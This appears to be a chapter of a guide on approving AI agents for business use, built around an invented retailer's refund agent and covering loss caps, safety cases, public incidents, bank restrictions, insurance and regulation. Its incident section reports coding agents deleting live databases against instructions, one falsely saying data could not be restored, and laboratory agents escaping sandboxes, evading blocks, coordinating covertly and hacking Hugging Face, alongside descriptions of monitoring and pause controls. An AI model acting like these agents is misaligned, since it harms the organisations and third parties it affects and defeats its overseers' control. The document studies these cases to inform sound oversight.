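This comparison shows why expected loss is not enough to decide on approval. The agent without a cap would lose $29,000 a year on average and save $67,500, so the averages favour approving it. But in 199 years out of 200 the retailer would lose about $4,000, and in the other it would lose about $5 million. If it had $3 million in reserve, it would be accepting a chance of nearly 5 percent of going bankrupt within ten years, after which it would collect no more savings. A tolerance expressed only as a yearly average would not account for this risk, so the retailer also needs to limit the loss from any single incident to an amount it could survive.

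Approvers can forget what the organisation loses by refusing an agent, because nobody investigates an agent that was never launched. In its semiannual risk report of December 2025, the OCC warned that banks which invest too little in new technology and products may face "material risks to long-term bank performance", as quoted in RegReport's *OCC system risk report emphasizes innovation; economic, cyber risks eyed* (2025). This warning supports investing in technology generally, but it gives little help in deciding whether to approve a particular agent.

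If an organisation refuses to approve an agent, employees keep doing the work, and they can make mistakes too. If tired employees wrongly approved 0.3 percent of refunds, their mistakes would cost $12,000 a year, three times as much as the agent's. The approver should compare the agent's performance with that of the people who do the job now, including on their bad days.

On the other side, the $67,500 savings estimate comes from the refunds manager, who wants the agent approved. The retailer saves the money only if it reduces employees' hours or gives them something useful to do. Refusal is also easier to reverse than a bad launch. The retailer can approve the agent next spring if the evidence improves, but it may not be able to undo the damage from a runaway payment system. Often the best decision is to approve less than the manager asked for. Here, the cap removes nearly all of the risk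 of a very large loss while keeping nearly all of the savings.

### The same evidence, different decisions

Two retailers can agree on every probability in the table and still be right to make different decisions, because one could survive a loss that the other could not. Suppose they have the same agent and the same test results, and their payment provider cannot enforce a daily cap. A retailer with $200 million in reserve would regret losing $5 million in a runaway but would survive, so it can reasonably accept the risk and approve. A retailer with $3 million in reserve should refuse, because the same loss would exceed its reserve.

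They may also differ in the effect of a refusal. Suppose a charity uses a similar agent to send emergency cash after a flood. A day's delay would annoy the retailer's customers, but it could leave the families the charity serves without food. The charity could reasonably accept a higher rate of mistaken payments than the retailer, but it should probably be stricter about mistaken refusals. For instance, it could let the agent approve payments but have a person review every proposed refusal.

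The idea of risk tolerance is open to abuse, because a manager can use it to justify almost any decision. One safeguard is to write down the tolerance before anyone knows the results of the risk assessment. A limit of $30,000 means little if the manager chose it after learning that the expected loss was $29,000. It also matters who would bear the loss. A company with large reserves can risk more of its own money than a small one, but its wealth gives it no greater right to risk its customers' safety or privacy.

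### Harms without a price

The calculation works for refunds because the money belongs to the retailer, and later savings can replace it. It doesn't work for an agent that cancels hospital appointments or stops somebody's housing benefit. A hospital could put a price on each wrongly cancelled scan and subtract the total from the savings, but it would then approve any agent that saved enough, however many patients were harmed. Patients would suffer the harm while someone else received the savings, and those who died could not be compensated.

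When a use affects people's rights, the law sets some limits that apply however much the organisation would save. A bank may not refuse people loans because of their race and treat the fines as an expense. Lawyers who have analysed the OCC's framework stress that using AI does not change a bank's existing legal obligations.

Public bodies put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death to decide how much protection to buy for the public, for example when they choose which dangerous road junction to rebuild. They need some such value to divide a limited budget, but this practice doesn't entitle an organisation to expose particular people to serious harm because the savings are large enough.

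An approver should therefore consider these harms before the savings. They should ask whether the agent needs this power at all, whether a person would catch a mistake before it took effect, and whether anyone affected could appeal in time. If the answers are bad, the savings are irrelevant. The refund agent poses a minor version of the problem because its emails could disclose a customer's address. That would be a nuisance for most customers, but it could be dangerous for someone hiding from a violent former partner. The retailer can't tell which customers are in that position, so it should insist on the fixed-template email tool to minimise the danger.

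### The signed decision

The finance director approves the capped version and signs a short record of what she has accepted:

- **Permitted use:** the statement of purpose, word for word.
- **Residual risk:** about 50 bad refunds a year, and up to $20,000 in any 24 hours if the agent runs out of control.
- **Conditions for going live:** the engineer has tested the corrected cap, the email tool uses only the template, and staff have stopped all refunds within an hour in a drill.
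- **Suspension:** the agent stops paying if any refund lacks a matching entry in the policy engine's log, or if employees find five bad refunds in a week.
- **Fresh approval:** before any change of model, new tool, higher limit or new group of customers, and in any case after a year.

One person signs the approval because she controls the budget that would cover a loss and has the authority to stop the agent. If she had neither, her signature would only show whom to blame. She can accept a financial loss for the company, but she can't accept a danger for the customer whose address might leak. The email template is therefore required before launch, and its absence can't be listed as an accepted risk.

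The figure of five bad refunds comes from a calculation. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the retailer expects one bad refund among the 1,000 it pays in a week. If the errors are independent, the number in a week follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. For an average of one:

P(k) = e⁻¹ / k!

The chance of five or more errors in a week is about 0.37 percent, so an agent that is no worse than expected would trigger a false suspension about once every five years. With a limit of three, that would happen about four times a year, and managers would soon learn to ignore the rule. However, the higher limit detects problems more slowly. If the error rate doubled to two a week, the chance of reaching five in any given week would be only about 5 percent. The retailer could add a monthly total to catch slow deterioration. The log rule has no such trade-off, since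 even one unmatched refund means something has bypassed the control.

The list of changes that require fresh approval guards against gradual expansion of the agent's role. If somebody adds store credit in March and raises the limit to $150 in June, by autumn the agent is doing a job that nobody approved. The OCC gives the example of an agent approved for internal research, which may need another review before it deals with customers or influences decisions. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may reassess each use after any material change, and may require approval at significant points in a system's life. The yearly expiry covers changes that nobody noticed, because somebody has to make the case again for the agent to keep its authority.

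### A formal safety argument, or paperwork

In aviation, railways and other dangerous industries, approvers often ask for a safety case. This is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. It begins with a claim and breaks it down into smaller ones until evidence can support each of them. For the refund agent, the main claim might be that a runaway will cost no more than $20,000. It depends on these claims:

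1. The agent cannot send money except through the payment system. The evidence is its list of tools and credentials, and a test in which an engineer tries other routes.
2. The payment system refuses the 201st refund in any 24 hours, and any refund above $100 that lacks an employee's approval. The evidence is a test of both limits, including several calls at once.
3. Somebody will stop a runaway within a day. The evidence is the drill.

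Writing the argument down can reveal a missing step that good test results hide. The retailer might have an excellent monitor and a clean record of 3,000 refunds, but neither supports the third claim. If staff have never practised stopping the agent, anyone reading the argument can see the gap, and a critic knows exactly which claim to challenge. The organisation can also use the argument to judge which later changes matter. For example, adding a second payment provider would undermine the first claim, but a new returns policy would not affect any of the three.

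Critics of safety cases say that they become paperwork. The people who write them usually know the conclusion before they begin and look for evidence to support it. The documents grow too long for the approver to read, and their length makes them look thorough. The best-known example is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed that the plane was safe because it had flown for about 30 years, and they had treated the work as form-filling.

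A company with a clean record of refunds could make that mistake. But without a written argument, the director would usually approve the agent because the figures look good and a trusted colleague is confident. That reasoning is no less biased and much harder to check. The Nimrod case is better evidence against letting the people who want an approval write the argument unchallenged than against requiring a written argument.

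A safety case of one or two pages would be enough for the refund agent, and a Tier 4 tool doesn't need one. The engineer who challenges the proposal should write her own page on how the main claim could be false, and the finance director should read both the safety case and her page before signing. After a few years, the company can count how many of its safety cases led to a lower limit, an added control or a refusal. If none did, they have probably become a formality.

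## How incidents have changed approval decisions

The finance director guessed that the refund agent had a 0.5 percent chance a year of running out of control. Her company would need centuries of experience to check that guess, so she has to learn from failures elsewhere. Some people conclude from those failures that organisations should refuse certain uses for now, because agents keep failing in ways their owners had not imagined. Others think each incident shows which control was missing, so an approver should add that control and proceed.

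### Two deleted databases

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent could run commands on the live database, and Lemkin had told it to change nothing more without his permission. It deleted the database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It also told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but he recovered it. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and promising a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

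A similar incident happened nine months later at PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single call to the infrastructure provider Railway. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, describes a 30-hour outage and attributes the deletion to the agent misreading a routine task. Crane publicly warned of "systemic failures" at his suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that he blamed Railway as well as Cursor, because Railway's system wiped the backups after the main database was deleted.

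Both agents had instructions that should have prevented the deletion. Crane says his agent afterwards listed the safety rules it had broken, so the rules were available to the model but did not stop it. Three controls that predate AI agents would have helped: a credential that cannot delete live data, a backup the agent cannot reach, and a requirement that a person approve any deletion.

This supports the people who want to add controls, but an incident can reveal the right control without getting anyone else to adopt it. Replit's change protected only its own customers. PocketOS used other suppliers and still lost its database.

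Both cases are a reason to ask what the retailer's developers let their coding agents do. If a coding agent deleted the policy engine's log, the refund agent's suspension rule would lose the record it depends on. The refund agent itself cannot delete anything, so neither case is a reason to stop it from handling refunds.

### Pauses and restarts at the laboratories

AI laboratories use their own agents before anyone else does, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an internal model that can work alone for very long periods. OpenAI let a limited group of employees use it under monitoring. In one test, the model found a better way to train a small language model for a public contest. Its instructions allowed it to post the result only on Slack, which OpenAI uses for internal messaging.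 After about an hour, it had escaped its sandbox and posted the result publicly on GitHub.

OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six successive record-breaking entries cite it. The disclosure did little harm, but nobody could undo it. In another run, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its task and worked around a block. OpenAI says each step in such a run can look acceptable while the full sequence produces a result nobody would approve.

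OpenAI suspended access. It turned the failures it had observed into new tests, trained the model to keep following instructions over long runs, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. To check the new safeguards, the company replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misconduct than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention for several weeks.

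This is a sensible way to restart, though OpenAI gives no catch rate or number of cases. It is also lenient about what counts as low severity. One of the missed actions was a near miss, judged by what it could have done. The model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and the command did nothing only because it timed out.

#### The Hugging Face attack

On the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators connected a much worse failure to its own agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were allowed to attempt difficult hacking exercises on isolated computers, with reduced safeguards. They got out, communicated with each other without authorisation, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. At Hugging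 Face, they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained limited private data and the credentials for the company's messaging platform. OpenAI says its own customers' data were unaffected.

OpenAI had received warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May one of its teams saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet. On 5 July, after an outage, the company opened a security incident, repaired the affected service and restarted the exercises. The people leading that response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, and the attack began within a week. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led the company to the cause.

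The restart after 5 July was an approval decision made with an incomplete incident record. OpenAI had fixed the fault that caused the outage without knowing why its agents were causing it. An organisation can repeat this mistake on a small scale if it closes an incident as soon as the system is running again. The retailer tries to prevent this by requiring somebody to find and fix the cause before a demoted agent is restored.

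The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the exercises discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents with no acceptable way to give up had tried increasingly drastic methods. The refund agent can also face impossible tasks, such as a claim for an order that is missing from the system. Its instructions should make handing the case to an employee an acceptable result, and the organisation should not judge it only by the cases it closes.

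OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the changes the company had made by 18 August. It had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while it ran smaller-scale training and tests. The company also required stronger isolation and extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which models used tools. The monitoring system is now meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. Monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitors.

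A response time of one hour would be quick enough for the refund agent at its normal pace, since it issues 25 refunds an hour of up to $100 each and so could pay out at most $2,500 in that time. It would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds. An organisation should therefore compare its response time with the time an agent needs to do the worst thing it can, and block that action in advance if the response would come too late.

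#### A second escape

In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company had teams of agents try to escape from the research environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes offline environments for training and testing, so the company responded partly by removing permission to use the internet.

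According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

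At the end of September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI made this decision before any customer had used the model.

Anthropic's record is similar. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic nevertheless claimed its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Approvers should probably give little weight to a supplier's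 assurance that its controls make a pause unnecessary.

OpenAI's September escape happened a month after the company announced tighter isolation, so it can fairly be read as evidence that adding controls after each incident does not work. It can also fairly be read as progress, because OpenAI caught and contained this second escape, while the first went unexplained for over a week and reached another company. For the retailer, these incidents are weaker evidence than PocketOS, because the laboratories were testing unfinished models with reduced safeguards on hacking exercises, which a retailer would have no reason to give a refund agent.

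### Banks that refused outside agents

In September 2026 Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can fill in forms and make purchases, and some customers gave agents like it their banking passwords. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* reports that two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters on 22 October that major American banks were blocking such agents. Some agents had reportedly tried to do more than their users had asked, but the banks acted without any confirmed reports of customers losing money.

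The restrictions differ, as National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* and the press reports make clear:

| Institution | What it does about outside agents | What it still allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Blocks them from acting in retail customers' accounts | Read-only data through approved connections |
| Citigroup | Bars them from logging in or making transactions | Limited read-only data through some approved providers |
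| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | Is building connections that cannot move money |
| Morgan Stanley | Blocks them from its platforms | – |
| Bank of America | Limits their access to deposits | Wants a person to authorise any money leaving an account |
| Wells Fargo | Puts the risk on the customer, under terms effective from 24 November | Use of agents, which the bank may limit or end at any time |

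The security argument for a block is strong. An agent with a customer's password has all of the customer's permissions, and the bank can't set a lower limit for an agent it can't tell apart from the customer. Read-only connections solve much of this problem because they let an agent report a balance but not send money.

The record of incidents is thin. Schwab's chief executive said the firm blocked 10 to 20 attempts a week to move clients' money. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had seen no rogue agents on its systems. National Law Review also lists a commercial motive, since an agent could move a customer's savings from a current account paying about 0.1 percent to an alternative paying 3.3 to 5 percent. By one estimate, this would cost banks $47 billion a year.

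JPMorgan is also piloting its own tool, Smart Cash, which forecasts a user's cash flow and moves funds to earn more, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). This gave the bank a second reason to block outside agents, so the block is poor evidence of how dangerous they are. The bank's security concerns may still be sincere, since it can limit and monitor its own tool.

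David Sacks, a technology investor, argues that most of the reported activity was customers sharing passwords, which may break a bank's terms but is not a cyberattack. The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026) quotes his view that banks should support agents that act for customers. He points to American Express, an authorised connection in Muse that lets users grant, limit and revoke access. He accepts read-only access as an interim step and wants caution about anything more. He and the banks disagree mainly about how soon an agent should be able to move money, and JPMorgan has set no date for this.

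Sellers are also divided over whether to accept orders from AI agents. Arvinte (2026), in *Roboții AI încep să facă plăți cu cardul*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon blocked purchases by Muse in September and that United Airlines will keep assistants out of its booking systems. Walmart lets customers authorise agents and can tell agents' orders from ordinary ones. The payments company Stripe offers single-use virtual cards for the exact price of a purchase, which limits what an agent can spend but makes returns harder to process. The invented retailer would soon have this problem, because its agent may send refunds only to the card used for payment. Customers' agents may also file many claims. If they filed 400 in a day, the cap of 200 refunds would limit the retailer's losses but leave honest customers waiting.

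### What incident databases record

Two public databases collect failures of this kind. The OECD's monitor works from news articles. Its entries summarise each event and explain why it counts as an incident or a hazard (an event that could have led to harm), with a label stating that AI generated the summary. The AI Incident Database's record of the PocketOS case reproduces the text of a press report. Both databases are useful for finding out what can go wrong. For example, an approver could read twenty entries about agents with database access and use them to write a good list of questions.

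An approver can't work out from incident databases how often a use goes wrong, because that requires dividing the number of incidents by the number of uses. Nobody publishes, for example, how many times coding agents had access to a live database and left it intact. The number of entries also isn't a count of separate failures, because a response to an incident can have its own entry. OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), for instance, is about the pause that followed the attack.

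Reporting is also selective. Crane, a founder, chose to write publicly about his disaster, but another company might have restored a backup and told nobody. PYMNTS's *Meta Staffers Say Muse AI Agent Made Unauthorized Booking* (2026) covers Meta employees' internal complaints about unrequested actions, access to private apps and invented information, which became public only because the press learned of them. According to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*, Axios' sources said in late September that leading AI companies were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents, far more than they had disclosed. Many of those may be trivial, but outsiders can't tell without a shared definition of an incident.

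Near misses are the largest gap in the public record of incidents. A news-based database can include one only if a journalist hears of it, and a retailer whose policy engine blocks a payment to a stranger's card learns something valuable but has no reason to announce it. The public record therefore contains mostly cases in which every control failed, and provides little evidence about which controls work.

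### How incidents can rise while risk falls

The number of entries in a database depends on three quantities:

entries = uses × incidents per use × share of incidents that become public

A reader sees only the result. In this example, with invented figures for a whole industry, agents become four times safer between the first year and the second:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 100 million |
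| Serious incidents per million uses | 10 | 2.5 |
| Serious incidents | 100 | 250 |
| Share that become public | 10% | 40% |
| Database entries | 10 | 100 |

Entries rise tenfold and real incidents rise by a factor of 2.5, although each use is 75 percent less risky. Entries can also fall while risk rises. If the number of uses stayed at 10 million, the rate rose from 10 to 40 incidents per million and companies became so secretive that only 2 percent of incidents became public, the database would gain 8 entries instead of 10. Readers would think agents had become slightly safer, although the risk of each use had quadrupled.

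The increase in harm matters even though the rate is falling, because the 250 incidents have more victims than the 100 did. A regulator may reasonably act on the total. The finance director is approving one use, so she needs the rate, preferably for agents with similar permissions and controls.

Suppose she reads about one runaway refund agent in a year. If 2,000 similar retailers use such agents and every runaway becomes public, the rate is 0.05 percent a year, a tenth of her guess. If only one runaway in ten becomes public, the rate is 0.5 percent, which matches her guess. If one in ten becomes public and there are only 200 such retailers, the rate is 5 percent. The article is consistent with all three rates, and a single event would be weak evidence even if she knew the number of retailers and the share of runaways that become public.

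### Whether insurers will pay

Insurers have a direct interest in estimating this rate, and some have responded by excluding the losses. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability. A company's existing policies may not fill the gap, because cover for computer crime often requires an outsider to have gained unauthorised access, whereas at PocketOS the company's own coding agent deleted the data.

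Some companies sell insurance for AI systems and set conditions on it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company ties insurance for agents to an audit against its own standard, and Armilla, which works with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, assesses an AI system before insuring losses from its poor performance. Too few claims are public to show whether their prices are right.

The refund agent's figures suggest why an insurer would want an audit. With the daily cap, the expected loss from a runaway is $100 a year, and without it $25,000. If there is even a 1 percent chance that somebody has switched the cap off, the expected loss becomes:

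0.99 × $100 + 0.01 × $25,000 = $349

If an insurer has even a small doubt that the cap works, the expected claim more than triples. The insurer can raise the premium to cover that doubt or require proof that the cap works. Requiring proof is better because it also reduces the chance of a loss.

Elsewhere, the cost of agents' mistakes is moving to customers. JPMorgan's new terms, effective from January 2027, treat everything an agent does with a customer's access as authorised by the customer. Meta, by contrast, offers Muse's users free cover for damage, loss and some other problems, up to $1,000 a claim. That would pay for an unwanted hotel booking but not for an emptied savings account. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* notes that responsibility for an agent's unintended payment remains unresolved. Until that changes, an approver should assume her organisation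 will bear the whole loss unless a policy or contract clearly says otherwise.

### Refuse for now, or add the missing control

People who want to refuse some uses for now can cite OpenAI's experience. The company repaired a fault in July and suffered a serious attack within a week, then tightened its isolation in August and had another escape in September. If each repair covers only the last failure, the next one will have a different cause. OpenAI has some of the world's best engineers and more reason than most to watch its agents, while a small company with weaker monitoring may not notice a failure until a customer complains.

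The other side can reply that most organisations are not running hacking exercises, and that the same ordinary failures keep happening. At SaaStr and PocketOS, agents deleted live databases, although their work did not require the power to do so. The Blaze reports that another agent deleted the whole inbox of a Meta safety researcher who had asked it to manage her email. Preventing these losses required no new research. A restricted credential and a separate backup would remove most of the danger, so refusing every coding agent because of these incidents would give up the benefits for little added safety.

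Refusing to approve a use can also lead people to do it secretly. If a bank offers no approved way to connect an agent, customers who want one to pay their bills may give it their passwords. Employees can similarly give an agent their company login. In these cases, the refusal protects people only if the organisation can enforce it.

For the refund agent, the choice depends on the cap. Refusing it costs $67,500 a year in employees' time, and ordinary errors cost $4,000. Without a cap, approval stops paying for itself when the yearly chance p of a $5 million runaway satisfies:

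4,000 + p × 5,000,000 > 67,500

That happens when p is above 1.27 percent. A few credible reports from similar retailers could raise the director's estimate from 0.5 percent to above that level, even without considering the danger of bankruptcy. With the cap, three runaways in a year would cost $60,000, and the retailer would still come out slightly ahead. News of incidents could therefore reverse the decision made without the cap, but would hardly affect the decision made with it, provided that staff stop each runaway within a day and the only harm is lost money.

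The case for refusal is therefore strongest where nobody can cap the harm. A daily limit would not have helped once OpenAI's model had published the training method, and a leaked home address is worse. In such uses, an approver who knows a control is missing should refuse until someone has added it and tested it on that system. Where the loss is reliably capped, the approver can usually allow the use and learn from what happens.

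An organisation that refuses approval should also state what evidence would change its decision. OpenAI ended its September pause after testing its new defences and fixing the flaws it found, although outsiders may doubt that this was enough. Without a stated condition, a temporary refusal easily becomes permanent, or lasts only until a competitor launches a product and people forget the reason for the refusal.

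When the director reads about a new incident, she can ask whether her agent is able to take the kind of action that caused the damage, which control would have stopped it, and when her company last tested that control. If the agent can't take that action, the approval can stand. If it can and nobody has tested the control, she should block the action the same day and allow it again after the test.

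### Reporting that would settle it

To decide between the two views, researchers would need companies to report how many uses they run as well as how many fail. Each report would cover a defined type of agent, such as those that can pay money or delete data, and would list the number of actions, the serious incidents, the near misses and the controls in place at the time. An independent body would have to keep the reports confidential, because few companies will describe a near miss to their customers. One model is the system NASA runs for American aviation, which collects confidential reports from pilots and others. Those reports are voluntary, so they do not give an incident rate by themselves, but accident investigators can also use airlines' records of flights and hours flown.

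Organisations can learn much more about which controls work by pooling their incident data. Suppose agents without a certain control cause 10 serious incidents per million uses, and agents with it cause 2.5. By the calculation used earlier to size a product trial, each group would need about 1.7 million uses to detect that difference. The retailer issues 50,000 refunds a year, so it would need 35 years to supply one group. Thirty-five similar retailers with the control and 35 without could supply both groups in a year. Somewhat more retailers would be needed if failures came in clusters, for instance because many retailers used the same model and it received a bad update.

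Careful companies are more likely to adopt the control, and they may have fewer incidents for other reasons. Comparing each company's incident rate before and after it adds the control would help. Having a randomly chosen group of companies add it a few months later would be better.

If serious incidents were concentrated among agents that lacked well-known controls, approvers could reasonably respond to each incident by adding the controls it showed were missing. If agents with all those controls kept failing at nearly the same rate, in ways that no earlier incident had revealed, those who want to refuse high-stakes uses for now would have the better case.

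## Which practices are treated as standard

A "standard" practice may be one that a law requires, that an official or standards body recommends, or that most organisations follow. A practice can meet one of these tests without meeting the others, and a well-known control may be neither compulsory nor widely used.

The difference matters most after something goes wrong. If the refund agent emails one customer's address to another, the customer's lawyer and the retailer's insurer will both ask whether the retailer did what a careful organisation would have done. The retailer will want to show more than that it followed its own policy.

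### What the law requires, and when

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. One group, listed in Annex III, covers areas such as employment, education, essential services, law enforcement and migration, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*. Another group is AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices.

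The company that develops a high-risk system, called the provider, must build it so that it records events automatically and so that people can oversee it. An organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, has separate duties, which appear in full on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. For example, an employer that uses an agent to screen job applicants must:

- follow the provider's instructions, and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
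- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise
- suspend the system if normal use may present a risk as the Act defines it, and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay
- report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities
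- tell the applicants, and any workers affected, that it is using the system.

Article 26 requires oversight but doesn't require a person to approve each action. Financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026 for the Annex III group, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* says the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 26. The copy of the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the amendment kept the article's opening duties on instructions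 and oversight.

The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* attributes the delay mainly to unfinished harmonised standards, the detailed technical documents that companies could use to show compliance. Official guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk, and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines.

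The refund agent is almost certainly not high-risk, because deciding whether to refund a coat falls outside all of these areas. Even in 2028, the retailer would probably have no duties under Article 26 for running it. Another part of the Act already requires that people in the EU be able to tell when a new system they are talking to is a chatbot.

British data protection law uses a different test for oversight, which is whether a person really took part in the decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on this in March 2026. According to a summary by EthicAI, a British company that assesses how organisations govern AI, in its response to the FSB's June consultation, the reviewer must have the authority, discretion and information to change the outcome, and must review every decision before it takes effect.

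A lender that reviewed only a tenth of its refusals would therefore be making the rest by solely automated means, whatever it called them in its policy. It would have to tell applicants about those decisions and let them respond, contest the result and get a person to intervene. A lender can lawfully automate its decisions or involve people in them, but nominal human involvement doesn't exempt it from these safeguards. The guidance is still a draft. It covers significant decisions about people, such as credit decisions, so it probably doesn't affect most refunds.

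### Singapore's framework

Singapore has published the official guidance most directly relevant to the retailer. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* at Davos on 22 January 2026. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as guidance for organisations that build or buy agents. Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* lists it among the country's non-binding frameworks.

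IMDA, which wrote the framework, issued version 1.5 in May after more than 60 companies had commented. The new version also covers risks from several agents working together, measures of how well people review, and procedures for handling changes. In one of its examples, a customer support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. The framework has four parts, which IMDA calls dimensions.

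**Assess and bound the risks upfront.** An organisation should first ask whether the task needs an agent, since an ordinary program with fixed steps may do it better. It should then estimate how likely a failure is and how bad it would be. Failures are worse if the agent can reach sensitive data, change records or take actions that can't be reversed. They are more likely if the task is complex, the agent chooses its own steps, or it reads content from outside the organisation. The organisation should give each agent only the tools it needs, list it in a central register under its own identity, and have a way to take it offline. An agent should not have wider permissions than the person it acts for. Like Brooker, IMDA generally prefers limits in software to instructions in a prompt.

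Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, scored each type of internal IT request by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the safest 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, by itself, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30 percent, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes.

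This method is sensible, but it depends on judging reversibility correctly. Dayos puts access requests in the safest group because staff can withdraw access later. But if the agent gave access to the wrong person, that person could copy the files before anybody noticed. Under the same method, the retailer's agent probably couldn't pay any refund on its own, because the company can't reliably get the money back.

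IMDA wants organisations to make humans meaningfully accountable for AI agents. Leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security staff run test attacks on them and protect them, and users report problems. Contracts should set out what each supplier must do. IMDA also wants organisations to define when a person must approve an action. This can include high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear, and reviewers may have to write down a reason for their decision on the riskiest actions. If no reviewer is available, the action should not go ahead. Organisations should also track how often reviewers overrule the agent and how quickly they respond.

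IMDA gives payments and emails as examples of irreversible actions. Read literally, this means an employee would have to review all 200 refunds a day. But elsewhere the framework describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, so it also allows the retailer's $100 rule. Two companies could therefore both follow the framework, yet one could spend nine more hours a day on checking than the other.

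Before launch, testers should check an agent's whole sequence of actions as well as its final answer, including whether it uses the right tools in the right order and requests approval when it should. They should repeat each test because the agent may behave differently the next time. Google and Singaporean agencies tested an agent that fills in applications for social assistance and found that it often included irrelevant personal details. In its recorded reasoning, the agent sometimes classed these details as relevant and sometimes treated everything it had been given as required.

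After launch, the organisation should extend the agent's use gradually, as GovTech did with its coding assistants, and monitor it continuously. Each type of alert should have a planned response, from a scheduled review to an immediate halt. Nobody should be able to delete the record of a failure.

To enable **end-user responsibility**, organisations should tell customers at the start that they are dealing with an agent, what it can do and whom to contact if something goes wrong. Employees who work with agents need training, and enough practice to do the job without the agents. For the retailer, this means keeping staff who can process refunds by hand when the agent is switched off.

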